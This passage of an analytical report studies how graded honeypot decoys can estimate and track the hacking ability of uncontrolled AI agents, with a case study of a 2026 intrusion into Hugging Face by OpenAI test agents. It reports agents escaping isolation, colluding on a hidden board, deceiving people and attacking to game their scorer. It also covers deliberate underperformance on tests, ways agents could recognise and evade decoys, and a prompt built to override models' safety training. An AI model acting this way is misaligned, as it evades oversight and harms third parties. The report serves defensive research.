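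Both companies sell decoys. Their tests also measure whether an agent touches a canary, not whether it believes the canary is real. The only way to check whether a stolen password works is to try it, so an agent that is 70% sure a password is fake may still use it. Agents in Tracebit's context-bomb tests were told to explore the whole environment and do as much as they could, which makes contact with a canary more likely. A loose agent with a narrower aim might touch far fewer canaries.

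A warning can make an agent look much weaker, as it did with people. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client* (2026) reports that telling agents that deception might be present cut full compromises from 20% of runs to 3%. On the scale used for the worked estimate, with a slope of 0.7, that fall on a single tier would look like an eightfold drop in ability, even though only one remark in the agent's instructions had changed.

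Cox (2026) points out in *Context bombs* that defenders can't use this effect, because they don't write the attackers' prompts. They also can't rule it out, because a loose agent may have written itself a note about honeypots months ago that the operator will never see. It would help to run every known agent on the tiers with and without a warning, and to treat the gap between the results as part of the uncertainty in the ability estimate.

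### Holding back on purpose

An agent that recognises a decoy may leave, but it could also stay and deliberately fail if it had a motive, such as keeping defenders from learning which of their systems it can enter.

Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Both the model and people were better at spotting tests that involved agents than those that involved ordinary chat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

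Some models have also underperformed on purpose. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model read that it might not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and then deliberately answered some of the questions wrongly. The researchers had designed the situation to provide a motive, so the result shows that models can do this but not how often they would do it unprompted. An agent that hides its ability well leaves the same decoy logs as one that lacks it, so the logs can't show which happened.

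Laboratories can partly correct for underperformance by training a model further on the task until it performs at its best. A decoy operator cannot do this because it has no access to the attacking agent's weights. The nearest substitute is to compare the attack with calibration runs of the same model, harness and budget, though a poor result could also be due to bad luck or a lack of interest.

### Borrowed tools, help and remembered solutions

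Ready-made tools can make an agent look more skilled than it is. Roh and colleagues cite an October 2026 Microsoft report on a large state-run campaign that used ARTEX, a tool that a beginner can also download.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Ability includes an agent's present tools, so a purchased exploit that opens a 4-hour tier shows what the agent can do to every system with that flaw, but not that it could get past a different 4-hour defence. Custom programs that nobody else runs help here too, since no existing tool can contain an exploit for them. If an agent clears the tiers with well-known software but fails at equally difficult ones with custom programs, its tools probably account for much of its success.

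Other agents can also contribute to an attack. According to METR, the OpenAI agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. AISI found more cases in a test that ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks with internet access. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic shared break-in tools and deceived people. Techzine describes how one of them left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub telling other agents to reuse existing accounts.

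If agents share what they learn, a decoy might record one visitor using the knowledge of several. Giving each visitor a slightly different flaw to exploit stops agents from passing on a finished solution, although they can still exchange general advice. An agent that can reliably get help is dangerous whether or not the attack is all its own work, so an estimate for the whole group may be more useful to defenders. That estimate would be too high for any member that later worked alone.

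People can also help an agent by choosing its targets or rescuing it when it is stuck. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to distinguish highly autonomous agents that are under human control from those that are not.

An agent that has already seen a decoy's solution will score above its ability, while one that has learned to recognise the design may leave early and score below it. Tracebit expects its research on deception to enter models' training data soon, so an agent might know a design without having visited the decoy. The operator can check for remembered solutions by giving a returning agent a new decoy of the same tier. If the agent solves the old decoy in three minutes but fails at the new one, the first result mostly reflects memory.

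Shortcuts past the intended defence usually inflate a score, but the July intrusion is an exception. The models avoided the test OpenAI had set them, so any answers they stole would not show whether they could have solved it. According to McKerchar, though, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which is impressive in itself. An operator who scores the route a visitor took would give it full credit for exploiting the flaw and none for the intended defence.

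### Agents that never visit

Decoys record only agents that attack the kinds of system the decoys imitate. Suppose there are 100 unmonitored agents, of which 20 are highly able. If half of the less able agents attack decoys but only a tenth of the highly able ones do, the operator will see 40 less able agents and 2 highly able ones. Highly able agents would make up about 5% of the agents seen, although they are 20% of the population. Running the same decoys for longer wouldn't correct this, because the same agents would keep staying away.

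An able agent might stay away from the decoys without suspecting them. It could rent servers with money earned from legitimate online work. It could also buy working logins to company networks from access brokers, criminals who sell access to networks they have already broken into. It would then have no need to attack a machine on the open internet. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that honeypots can't observe an AI system that works entirely offline, for example by writing malware for somebody else to use.

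The size of this bias is unknown. As of early 2026, Palisade Research's honeypot had reportedly recorded over 21 million connection attempts and 14 potential AI agents, three of which passed both of its tests. These figures come mostly from indiscriminate attacks on low-value servers, so they provide little evidence about agents that choose their targets carefully.

Duong (2006), in *Comparisons of Attacks on Honeypots with Those on Real Networks*, compared security alerts on a honeypot with those on the network of a US naval college. The patterns differed, and Duong concluded that further experiments were needed to explain why. The difference suggests that an operator shouldn't assume honeypot traffic is typical. However, the two networks had different machines, so they may not have attracted different attackers.

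Decoys inside real companies' networks would catch some agents that had bought access. An operator could also leak decoy logins where brokers find them, much as Barron and Nikiforakis did on hacker forums. Neither measure would reveal an agent that doesn't break into any systems.

### Could the best agents fool the decoys?

A capable agent has more ways to hide its ability than a weak one. It can recognise more decoys, loses less by skipping a suspicious target, and can fail more convincingly. Graded decoys would then be most accurate for weak agents, which matter least, and a reassuring result could mean that dangerous agents have learned to avoid the decoys.

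The evidence partly supports this objection. Tracebit has found that more capable models are harder to deceive. With all nine of Tracebit's deceptive techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.6 Cyber and three Chinese models reached none in 40 runs. But almost none of the Tularosa participants, who were skilled professionals, could identify a decoy, so an attacker can be good at breaking into systems and still fail to recognize decoys.

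Once the operator has ruled out leaks, shortcuts and outside help, passing a decoy is good evidence that an agent has at least the ability needed to pass it, however deceptive the agent is. Defenders also want to know the upper limit of the agent's ability. A pass doesn't establish that limit, so it can justify raising an alarm but never calling one off.

A second reply is that varied decoys make it hard for an agent to deceive consistently without giving up real targets. If it recognises each decoy independently 80% of the time, it will recognise ten out of ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). It could avoid everything suspicious, but then it would miss real targets too. In the Tularosa study, people attacking networks with decoys targeted 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for people attacking networks without them.

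Failing on purpose is harder to do consistently than leaving. Suppose an agent passes all ten 1-hour decoys and deliberately fails all ten 4-hour ones, to suggest that its limit lies in between. With a slope of 0.7, an honest agent would produce a split this clean at most about once in 3,200 times. Real attempts are correlated, so honest agents produce clean splits more often than that, but the pattern would still deserve a closer look.

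It is also difficult for an agent to disguise which model it is. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* require a visitor to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, before they release a credential. The researchers used this writing, along with any model name the visitor gave, to pick the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of cases. When they told six models to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. But the instruction covered only the name, so agents that also disguised their writing style might be harder to identify.

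Variety therefore makes it harder for an agent to stay and pretend. It does little about an agent that leaves whenever it is unsure, because that agent loses nothing by leaving a decoy and only one target among millions by leaving a real machine. Independence is also doubtful when one operator built all ten decoys. If they share a giveaway, an agent that recognises one may recognise them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that once somebody adds a detection method to a popular agent framework, every user of that framework has it.

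Stopping abruptly at a trap is evidence that an agent has recognised the decoy. Suppose the operator initially puts the chance of recognition at 20%. The agent has been attacking the 16-hour tier when it opens a file containing a canary token and disconnects within a minute. If 60% of agents that recognise a decoy leave this way and 10% of the others do, the chance that this one recognised it rises to 60%.

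In the worked estimate, the probability that the agent had even odds of completing a 64-hour task was 17.5% after a real failure and 50% with no attempt. If the operator treats recognising the decoy as making no attempt, the abrupt exit raises the estimate that combines both cases from 24% to 37%. This correction is useful because it stops the exit from counting as proof of weakness, but it only moves the estimate back towards what the operator believed before the failure. It is also the weakest of the replies, because a crash, a refusal or an owner switching the agent off could look the same as recognition.

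| Cause | Effect on the estimate | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Least effort | Too low | Leave no easy way past the harder tiers |
| Saved exploits | Too low | Use programs that nobody else runs |
| Unwanted bait | Too low | Vary the bait at random |
| Refusals | Too low | Record them separately from failures |
| Small budget | Too low if the agent spends more elsewhere or later | State the assumed budget |
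| Recognising the decoy | Too low | Calibrate with and without a warning |
| Holding back | Too low | Compare with runs of the same model |
| Ready-made tools and stolen exploits | Too high for unfamiliar targets | Use programs that nobody else runs |
| Help from people or agents | Too high for the agent alone | Give each visitor a different flaw |
| Prior exposure | Too high if it knows the solution, too low if it knows the decoy | Offer fresh versions |
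| Shortcuts | Usually too high | Score the route taken |
| Selection of visitors | Either way for the population, no estimate for absent agents | Place decoys in many settings, including inside networks |

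## Telling whether the agent is improving

Some errors that make a single estimate wrong have little effect on a comparison between two estimates. Suppose an agent always performs at a quarter of its ability and looks like a 1-hour agent in January and a 4-hour agent in July. Its real abilities were 4 and 16 hours, so the estimates still give the correct fourfold rise. But the error may change between estimates. If the agent reads about honeypots in April and becomes more cautious, it may look weaker in July even though it has improved.

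### Four explanations for more break-ins

Suppose visitors get past an operator's 4-hour decoys 50 times in January and 450 times in July. At least four things could have happened:

| Explanation | Effect on success rates | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent learned | Its own rate rises, probably gradually | It uses passwords or facts from earlier visits, and its model and harness seem unchanged |
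| The same agent got a better model or more computing power | Its own rate jumps | It still knows those facts, but its writing style or persistence changes |
| A more able agent arrived | The overall rate rises, but no earlier visitor's does | The strongest visits show no knowledge of earlier ones |
| Attacks became more common | Rates stay about the same | Attempts and successes rise together |

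The last explanation is the easiest to check. If there were 1,000 attempts in January and 9,000 in July, the success rate was 5% both times and the extra break-ins came from extra attempts. The operator has to group the visits by actor to tell the other three explanations apart.

An agent can become more able by learning or by getting a better model, since ability includes its current tools and computing budget. Defenders face the same danger today either way, but the source of the gain can affect how long it lasts. An agent that relies on somebody else's server may lose its gain when the owner notices, while one that has learned keeps the benefit for as long as it keeps its notes.

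Several agents can also improve at once because they all pick up the same tool. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports a steep rise in successful attacks by AI agents within about three weeks, driven by ready-made attack frameworks such as ARTEX. If unrelated actors improve by the same amount in the same month, a shared tool or a leak that made the decoys easier is a better explanation than each actor learning separately. An operator who followed only one actor might wrongly conclude that it had learned a great deal.

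### What MadPot's figures measure

Amazon's MadPot decoys recorded about 680,000 exploit attempts against known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, Sugue reports. That is a ninefold increase, while attempts against the other technologies MadPot tracks grew by roughly 80%. Attackers had become much more interested in AI software, but the totals don't show that they had become more skilled. Nine times as many attackers, or the same scripts run nine times as often, would produce the same increase, and any defence that stopped those scripts before would still stop them. The count would also have risen if Amazon had added more decoys that imitate AI software.

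Exploits aimed at AI software also reached new AI decoys sooner. The median wait was 19.5 hours in 2024 but only 107 minutes in 2026, when the quickest exploit took 87 seconds. If attacks arrive at random, eleven times as many would be enough to shorten the median wait this much, even if no attacker worked faster. AWS says attackers find MadPot's simulated workloads within about 90 seconds of launch, so many may just have added AI software to what they already scan for.

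Two other MadPot figures come closer to measuring skill. More than 70% of the AI-targeted exploits in 2026 were new to MadPot, and nearly half were aimed at flaws first disclosed that year. But these figures reflect the skill of whoever wrote the exploits, and one capable author can supply thousands of attackers who couldn't have written them.

Much of the traffic to such decoys never becomes an attempt. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 imitation language-model servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Roughly three quarters of the requests only checked what the server offered, for example by asking which models it had. Only about 6% of the addresses, or some 680, asked a model to generate anything.

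### Why reused decoys measure memory

To track the agent's skill, the operator has to estimate its ability again in each period. An agent that has solved a decoy once can solve it again from its notes, so leaving the same decoys online, though easiest, may not show whether the agent has improved.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of getting past any 16-hour decoy it hasn't solved, and its ability never changes. It attacks ten such decoys in January and gets past two of them on average. In April it gets past those two again and has another 20% chance at each of the other eight, so its expected success rate is 36% (1 − 0.8²). By July the rate is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Using a slope of 0.7, the operator would conclude that the agent's ability had more than doubled by April and nearly quadrupled by July.

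Fresh decoys remove most of this error. Some may remain if one person builds them all, because an agent might learn, for example, that this builder often leaves passwords in backup logs. That knowledge would help it with all of that builder's new decoys but with almost nothing else, so it makes sense to have several people design the decoys.

### Sealed batches and anchor tiers

Fresh decoys, however, may be easier than the old ones. If July's batch takes people half as long as January's, an unchanged agent will seem to have doubled its ability. A simple precaution is to build both batches at once, assign each decoy to January or July at random, and keep July's batch offline until July. Individual decoys will still differ, but neither batch will be systematically harder when built.

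Tracking that continues for years can't rely on building every batch of decoys in advance. Examiners who want to compare this year's pupils with last year's reuse some questions and keep them secret. The decoy equivalent is an *anchor tier*, a small set of decoys whose defences never change. Each actor should meet an anchor only once, because a second visit would measure memory. New visitors in each period can attack the same anchors, and the operator can run known agents on offline copies of both the anchors and the new batch.

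The known agents make the anchors useful. Suppose a downloaded model with a fixed harness and budget always clears 40% of the anchors, but clears 40% of January's batch and 60% of July's. July's batch is probably easier, and the operator can correct for the difference. If the model scores 40% on everything while an outside actor's success rate rises, the decoys probably aren't the reason, unless a leak has reached the actor but not the model.

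The operator has to keep an anchor's dates and background activity current without changing its defence, because an anchor whose files stop in January will look abandoned by July. Ordinary software is a poor choice for an anchor, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser at about $1,000 each. An anchor that ran such software could lose most of its difficulty in a day, which is another reason to use programs that nobody else runs.

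MadPot itself would make a poor anchor, because AWS constantly changes its behaviour to keep up with attackers.

### Drift and jumps

Once the operator has an estimate for each period, a model of change can connect them:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + d + Jₜ + eₜ

Here θₜ is the agent's ability in period t, d is a steady drift, Jₜ is a jump that is zero in most periods, and eₜ is small random variation. Gradual learning should appear mostly as drift, and a new model as a jump. The operator fits all the periods together so that one unusually good month doesn't count as progress unless the agent also does well in later months.

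Even good data may not distinguish steady drift in ability from a sudden jump. In this invented example, an actor makes 20 attempts a month at fresh 4-hour decoys. With steady drift, its ability doubles every two months, rising from 1.7 to 9.5 hours. With a jump, its ability rises from 2 to 8 hours after the third month.

| Month | Observed successes | Expected with drift | Expected with a jump |
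|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 13 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 13 | 14.1 | 13.4 |

The results are only 4.6 times as likely with this jump as with this drift, even though they look like an obvious jump. That ratio also assumes the operator had predicted when the jump would come. If the jump was equally likely to fall between any two neighbouring months, jump and drift explain the results about equally well. Both are more than 180 times as likely to produce these results as an unchanged 4-hour agent, so the operator can be confident that the actor improved but can't tell whether it did so suddenly or gradually.

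When two explanations fit the results equally well, outside information can show which is more likely. If a much better model became available to download in the fourth month, and the visitor's writing style changed at the same time, a jump in ability becomes far more plausible. The operator should write down model release dates before looking at the results, because it's easy to find some announcement near any month.

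### How many attempts a trend requires

The item response model gives the number of attempts needed to detect a change in ability. Each attempt contributes a²p(1 − p) units of information about ability, where a is the slope and p is the chance of success. An attempt contributes the most when the tier's difficulty matches the agent's ability, which makes p 0.5. With a slope of 0.7, that maximum is 0.49 × 0.25 = 0.1225 units.

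The standard error of an estimate from n independent attempts is about 1/√(0.1225n), and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is √2 times as large. If the operator wants a change of Δ doublings to equal two standard errors, each period needs

n = 8 / (0.1225 × Δ²) ≈ 65 / Δ²

| Change in human time | Attempts per period for two standard errors | Attempts per period to catch it 80% of the time |
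|---|---|---|
| 2 times (one doubling) | 65 | 132 |
| 4 times (two doublings) | 16 | 33 |
| 8 times (three doublings) | 7 | 15 |

The table includes the last column because 65 attempts are often too few to detect a doubling of the agent's ability. Even if its ability has doubled, chance will push the measured change below the two-standard-error threshold about half the time. The small numbers in the bottom row are rough, since the formula is an approximation that works best with many attempts.

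Detecting improvement takes more attempts when the decoy tiers are poorly matched to the agent's ability. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time in both periods, detecting one doubling at two standard errors takes about 181 attempts in each period. Uncertainty about the decoys' difficulty raises that number.

Watching many actors also produces false alarms. An unchanged actor will appear by chance to improve by more than two standard errors in about 2.3% of comparisons. An operator who makes one comparison a month for each of 20 unchanged actors would expect five or six false reports of improvement a year.

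A single loose agent may not supply 65 independent attempts in one period and another 65 in the next, and a careful one almost certainly wouldn't. Reworr's honeypot recorded only eight possible agents in about three months, and none had a series of graded defences to attack. Amazon's MadPot visitor carried out 94 actions, but getting past one defence can take dozens of actions, so these amount to far fewer than 94 attempts. Attempts on hard tiers also take a long time. If each lasted 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on the UK institute's Zero Energy network, 65 attempts in a row would take about six weeks.

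Repeated attempts at the same decoy add little information because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 and the agent makes five attempts at each decoy, the operator needs 39 decoys and 195 attempts to learn as much as 65 independent attempts would show.

An operator as large as Amazon could record enough attempts to track an agent's ability if the agent attacks everything it finds. A large group of copies that don't share what they learn could also produce enough attempts, but the trend would then describe the group. With one selective agent, the operator can usually detect only very large changes. Waiting longer reduces the number of attempts needed. If an agent's ability doubles every 4.7 months, tracking it takes about 65 attempts per period over one doubling and 16 over two, but waiting for the second doubling delays the warning by almost five months.

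### Hijacked models and overnight jumps

An agent could suddenly become much more capable by finding a better model to run on. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an attack agent that searches for language models left exposed on the internet and uses them to plan its break-ins. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that the operators sent their entire working prompt to a honeypot posing as an unprotected AI service. They apparently expected a real model to carry it out.

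The prompt gave the model about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, exploiting web software and controlling a network of hijacked machines, and allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The prompt was also written to override the safety training of commercial models, partly by describing the theft of passwords and keys as ordinary development work. The agent's targets included exposed model servers and the gateways companies use to reach their paid AI accounts.

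The hijacked model does the planning, so the agent's ability depends heavily on which model it hijacks. It might use a small model on a hobbyist's server one day and a leading commercial model through a company's gateway the next. With the same tools and notes, it might then get past defences that had always stopped it. The gap between neighbouring models can be enormous, as the AI Security Institute found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The agent's ability could fall again if the company closed the gateway, and drift alone would describe such a rise and fall badly.

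Nobody observed such a jump in this case. Poireault (2026) explains in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot never ran the agent's tools. The prompt therefore shows what the operators wanted, not what the agent achieved. The agent also had operators, although a loose agent that needed computing power could use the same method. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found another attacker running an attack tool on an exposed model server, where hundreds of model calls per attack cost the attacker nothing.

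A graded set should therefore include a few fake model servers. If a known actor asks one of them to plan an attack, the operator learns that the actor is looking for a new model. The operator then has good reason to estimate the actor's ability again before the next scheduled period.

### Comparing the track with the public frontier

An operator can also compare an agent's progress with that of the best publicly available models. Developers keep most of these on their own servers, so a loose agent can't simply copy them, but it can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

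AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for two other open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *how far behind are open models* argues that the general gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks suggest. If cybersecurity tests understated the gap by as much, correcting Epoch AI's estimate would raise it to about a year.

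If the best open-weight model lags the best closed one by six to seven months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model would handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. An operator who knew the closed model's ability exactly would need about 15 to 20 independent attempts to tell which of the two levels an agent was at. That is more realistic than 65 attempts in each of two periods, but still a lot for a single agent.

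An agent whose ability rises soon after each major open-weight release is probably replacing its model. If its ability rises between releases and the model seems unchanged, the cause is more likely to be learning, better tools or more computing power. An agent that outperforms every public model in calibration runs with similar tools and budgets might be running an unreleased model, but the operator should check for leaked passwords and outside help before concluding that.

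The comparison can't show which model an agent will use next, or whether it will replace its model. An agent that keeps its original model may fall further behind the frontier every month. Progress at the frontier is also hard to extrapolate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models.

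The lag between closed and freely downloadable models is more useful for planning defences. When a closed model first clears a tier in calibration, the operator can expect a freely downloadable one to clear it about half a year later. Defenders of real systems with similar protection have roughly that long to strengthen them, though an agent that hijacks access to the closed model could arrive the same week.

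## Checking the method against intrusions whose source became known

An ability estimate based on outside traces is hard to check because the source of an attack often stays unknown, but the source of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face became public. Hugging Face published its assessment of the attacker on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI later released much of what its records showed. The case can't test a full estimate, because the agents attacked real systems of unknown difficulty instead of graded decoys, but it can show how well a victim works out what attacked it and which mistakes would spoil an estimate.

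### The intrusion and its disclosure

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a set of cyber evaluations in which tens of thousands of agents attempted ExploitGym tasks, some of them impossible. According to METR's joint investigation with Redwood Research, the agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 8 July some set up a shared message board. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their base for the attack. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online.

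On 11 July, agents read files on Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went on to run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and download four private code repositories. They went from controlling one such server to gaining administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

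Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know of its role, asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI reported the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

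The two companies therefore made the connection by matching credentials and infrastructure, not by recognizing the attacker's style or skill. The server name alone wouldn't have identified the source, since an outsider who had also broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. The message board became public in early August, when OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026) summarises the talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI and METR published their full reports on 26 August.

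### The victim's reading and the operator's records

Hugging Face wrote the first of its two accounts, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing the source of the intrusion, so only that account was a blind reading. The company knew the source by the time it wrote *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and OpenAI had contributed to that account, as Forlini reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

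| | Hugging Face, 16 July (source unknown) | Hugging Face, 27 July (source known) | OpenAI and METR, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One autonomous agent framework | One autonomous agent, driven by several OpenAI models | About 700 agents, from about 1,200 on the message board |
| Model | Unknown: a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model | An internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
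| Aim | None given | To steal test answers | Mainly to understand the scorer, according to METR |
| Scale | More than 17,000 events | About 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters | More than 70,000 messages and files on the board |

The blind reading was right about autonomy. Hugging Face said that an AI agent system had driven the attack from end to end, and according to the later reports, no person directed the individual steps. The reading was also right about the sequence, in which the attackers entered through the system that processes datasets, took control of the underlying machines, collected credentials and used them to spread. Its guess that the attacker had built the harness on software for security research was close, since the agents were taking a security test.

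A decoy operator probably couldn't do this well using only its own logs. The 27 July reconstruction relied on some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face recovered from the base on Modal while it was stopping the attack. Those logs recorded commands that might never have been visible from Hugging Face's own servers.

Hugging Face did worse at identifying the model. It admitted that it didn't know which one the attacker had used, but it offered only two possibilities, neither of which was a developer testing its own unreleased model. That is understandable, because the recent precedents were criminal. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) mentioned the intrusion alongside Jadepuffer, a ransomware attack that Sysdig had described as the first completely autonomous one. Still, Hugging Face should have added a third possibility, "something else", and given it a substantial probability.

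Several leading open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone who had settled on the open-weight explanation might have started looking for the source in the wrong country. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

Miscounting the agents is the error that matters most for an ability estimate, and the second account still contained it. Hugging Face was struck that "the agent" rebuilt its tools in each new sandbox and kept returning to earlier leads. Because 700 agents were sharing notes, some of that persistence was probably one agent continuing another's work.

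Some evidence of a group was visible from outside. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that its commands were blocked because another agent's automated reports were filling a public Hugging Face dataset every few minutes. The other agent had ignored its requests to pause. One badly organised agent might also block its own commands, but a decoy operator who sees two streams of commands competing for the same channel has good reason to suspect at least two agents.

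### Why the motive was hard to see

The theory that the agents wanted test answers came from OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so it wasn't a mistake the victim made without knowing the source. Hugging Face's evidence seemed to support the theory, because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test.

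METR's investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning and came to a different conclusion. Many of the agents already had the secret strings they were supposed to capture. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating, so they hoped to find other agents' test runs on Hugging Face and learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have submitted the strings on the first day.

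An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would have opened the same five datasets. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion at first even though it had the transcripts, and its August account still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver. A decoy operator, with much less evidence, could record which bait an agent took but should be very cautious about explaining why.

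To estimate a visitor's ability, we need to know whether it was trying, but not its full motive. This visitor took 17,600 actions, so there is little doubt that it was trying. The motive matters more for explaining why a visitor stopped.

### Why the attack slowed down

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of actions on each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
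|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Building a base and a command channel |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

METR found that the fall after 11 July happened because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks that some outside process probably killed their runs. Interest was also fading, because nothing the agents had found at Hugging Face helped them with the scorer. One of the most active coordinators on the board had hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to its test, and seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. From outside, the same fall looks like an attacker that has got most of what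 it wanted or has run into stronger defences.

None of this shows the limit of the agents' ability. If the same intrusion had happened on graded decoys, with the agents halfway through a 64-hour tier on the night of 11 July, the log would have shown a sharp drop in effort followed by a failure. The operator should then have recorded a censored observation, but would have had no way of knowing that somebody else's computer had ended the attempt.

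### One able agent or 700 weaker ones

To estimate the agent's ability from the intrusion, an analyst would first need to know how long the same route would take a human. None of the published accounts gives this time. Hugging Face describes the individual weaknesses as familiar and says that a capable human attacker could have found them, but doesn't say whether that would take an afternoon or a month. The company could still find out by timing several professionals who haven't read about the attack as they try to break into a copy of the old system.

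Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident shows a failure of security operations more than the power of AI. He mainly criticizes OpenAI's test environment, where supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service with network access. According to noze, Hugging Face also had an old configuration error that let a single stolen credential open several groups of servers. A graded scale should therefore give an agent little more credit for reaching the last of those groups than for reaching the first.

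That lowers the estimate, but not to zero. According to OpenAI, the agents found and used previously unknown flaws both at Hugging Face and in the software they escaped through. On 16 July, Hugging Face couldn't have known about the escape, so its evidence left out part of the attackers' best work. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, goes much further than Horatau in the other direction and concludes that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit wherever one exists. One successful intrusion can't support that conclusion, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Many of those may be impossible, but nobody has shown that all of them are.

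The larger problem is deciding whose ability the intrusion measures. Suppose the whole route would take a skilled person 16 hours. A single agent with an ability of 16 hours would have a 50% chance of completing it. If 700 independent agents each had a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one completed it would also be about 50% (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). With the slope of 0.7 used earlier, each of those agents would have an ability of about one minute.

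The formula isn't reliable over such a distance, and these agents weren't independent. But the comparison shows that a break-in reveals little about any one attacker when the analyst doesn't know how many took part.

METR's account rules out the one-minute reading. The agent that found the exposed credentials also found the first way to read Hugging Face's files, about 19 hours later. That afternoon, a different agent became the first to run commands on the servers. Individual agents were clearly capable of difficult steps, but they also had a great deal of help. Other agents had already found routes to the internet, set up the base on Modal and suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials.

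METR judges that the group did several things that a similarly able agent probably couldn't have done alone, even over a long run. Its clearest examples come from the projects to fool the scorer, in which some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. OpenAI says that pooling work and computing power let the agents achieve far more than one might alone. Neither gives a figure for how far one agent would have got at Hugging Face, so an estimate for a single agent would be mostly guesswork.

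The budget is also uncertain. Hugging Face's log contains about 25 actions per attacking agent on average, but the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Most of the effort went into reasoning, messages and work that didn't involve Hugging Face's systems. METR's published account omits the exact budgets at OpenAI's request, so even now an outsider couldn't know what budget to use for a calibration run.

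An outsider also couldn't run the right model. OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI has since restricted access to the model, and METR's investigators couldn't query it. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor substitute. One Sol agent reproduced the method for running commands on a Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked it when it tried to reach more of the system.

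The intrusion therefore supports an estimate of what a large group with a large budget and shared notes can do. That estimate is useful to a company that might face a similar group, but it would greatly exaggerate the danger from one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol on a rented server.

### How far to trust records from the agents' side

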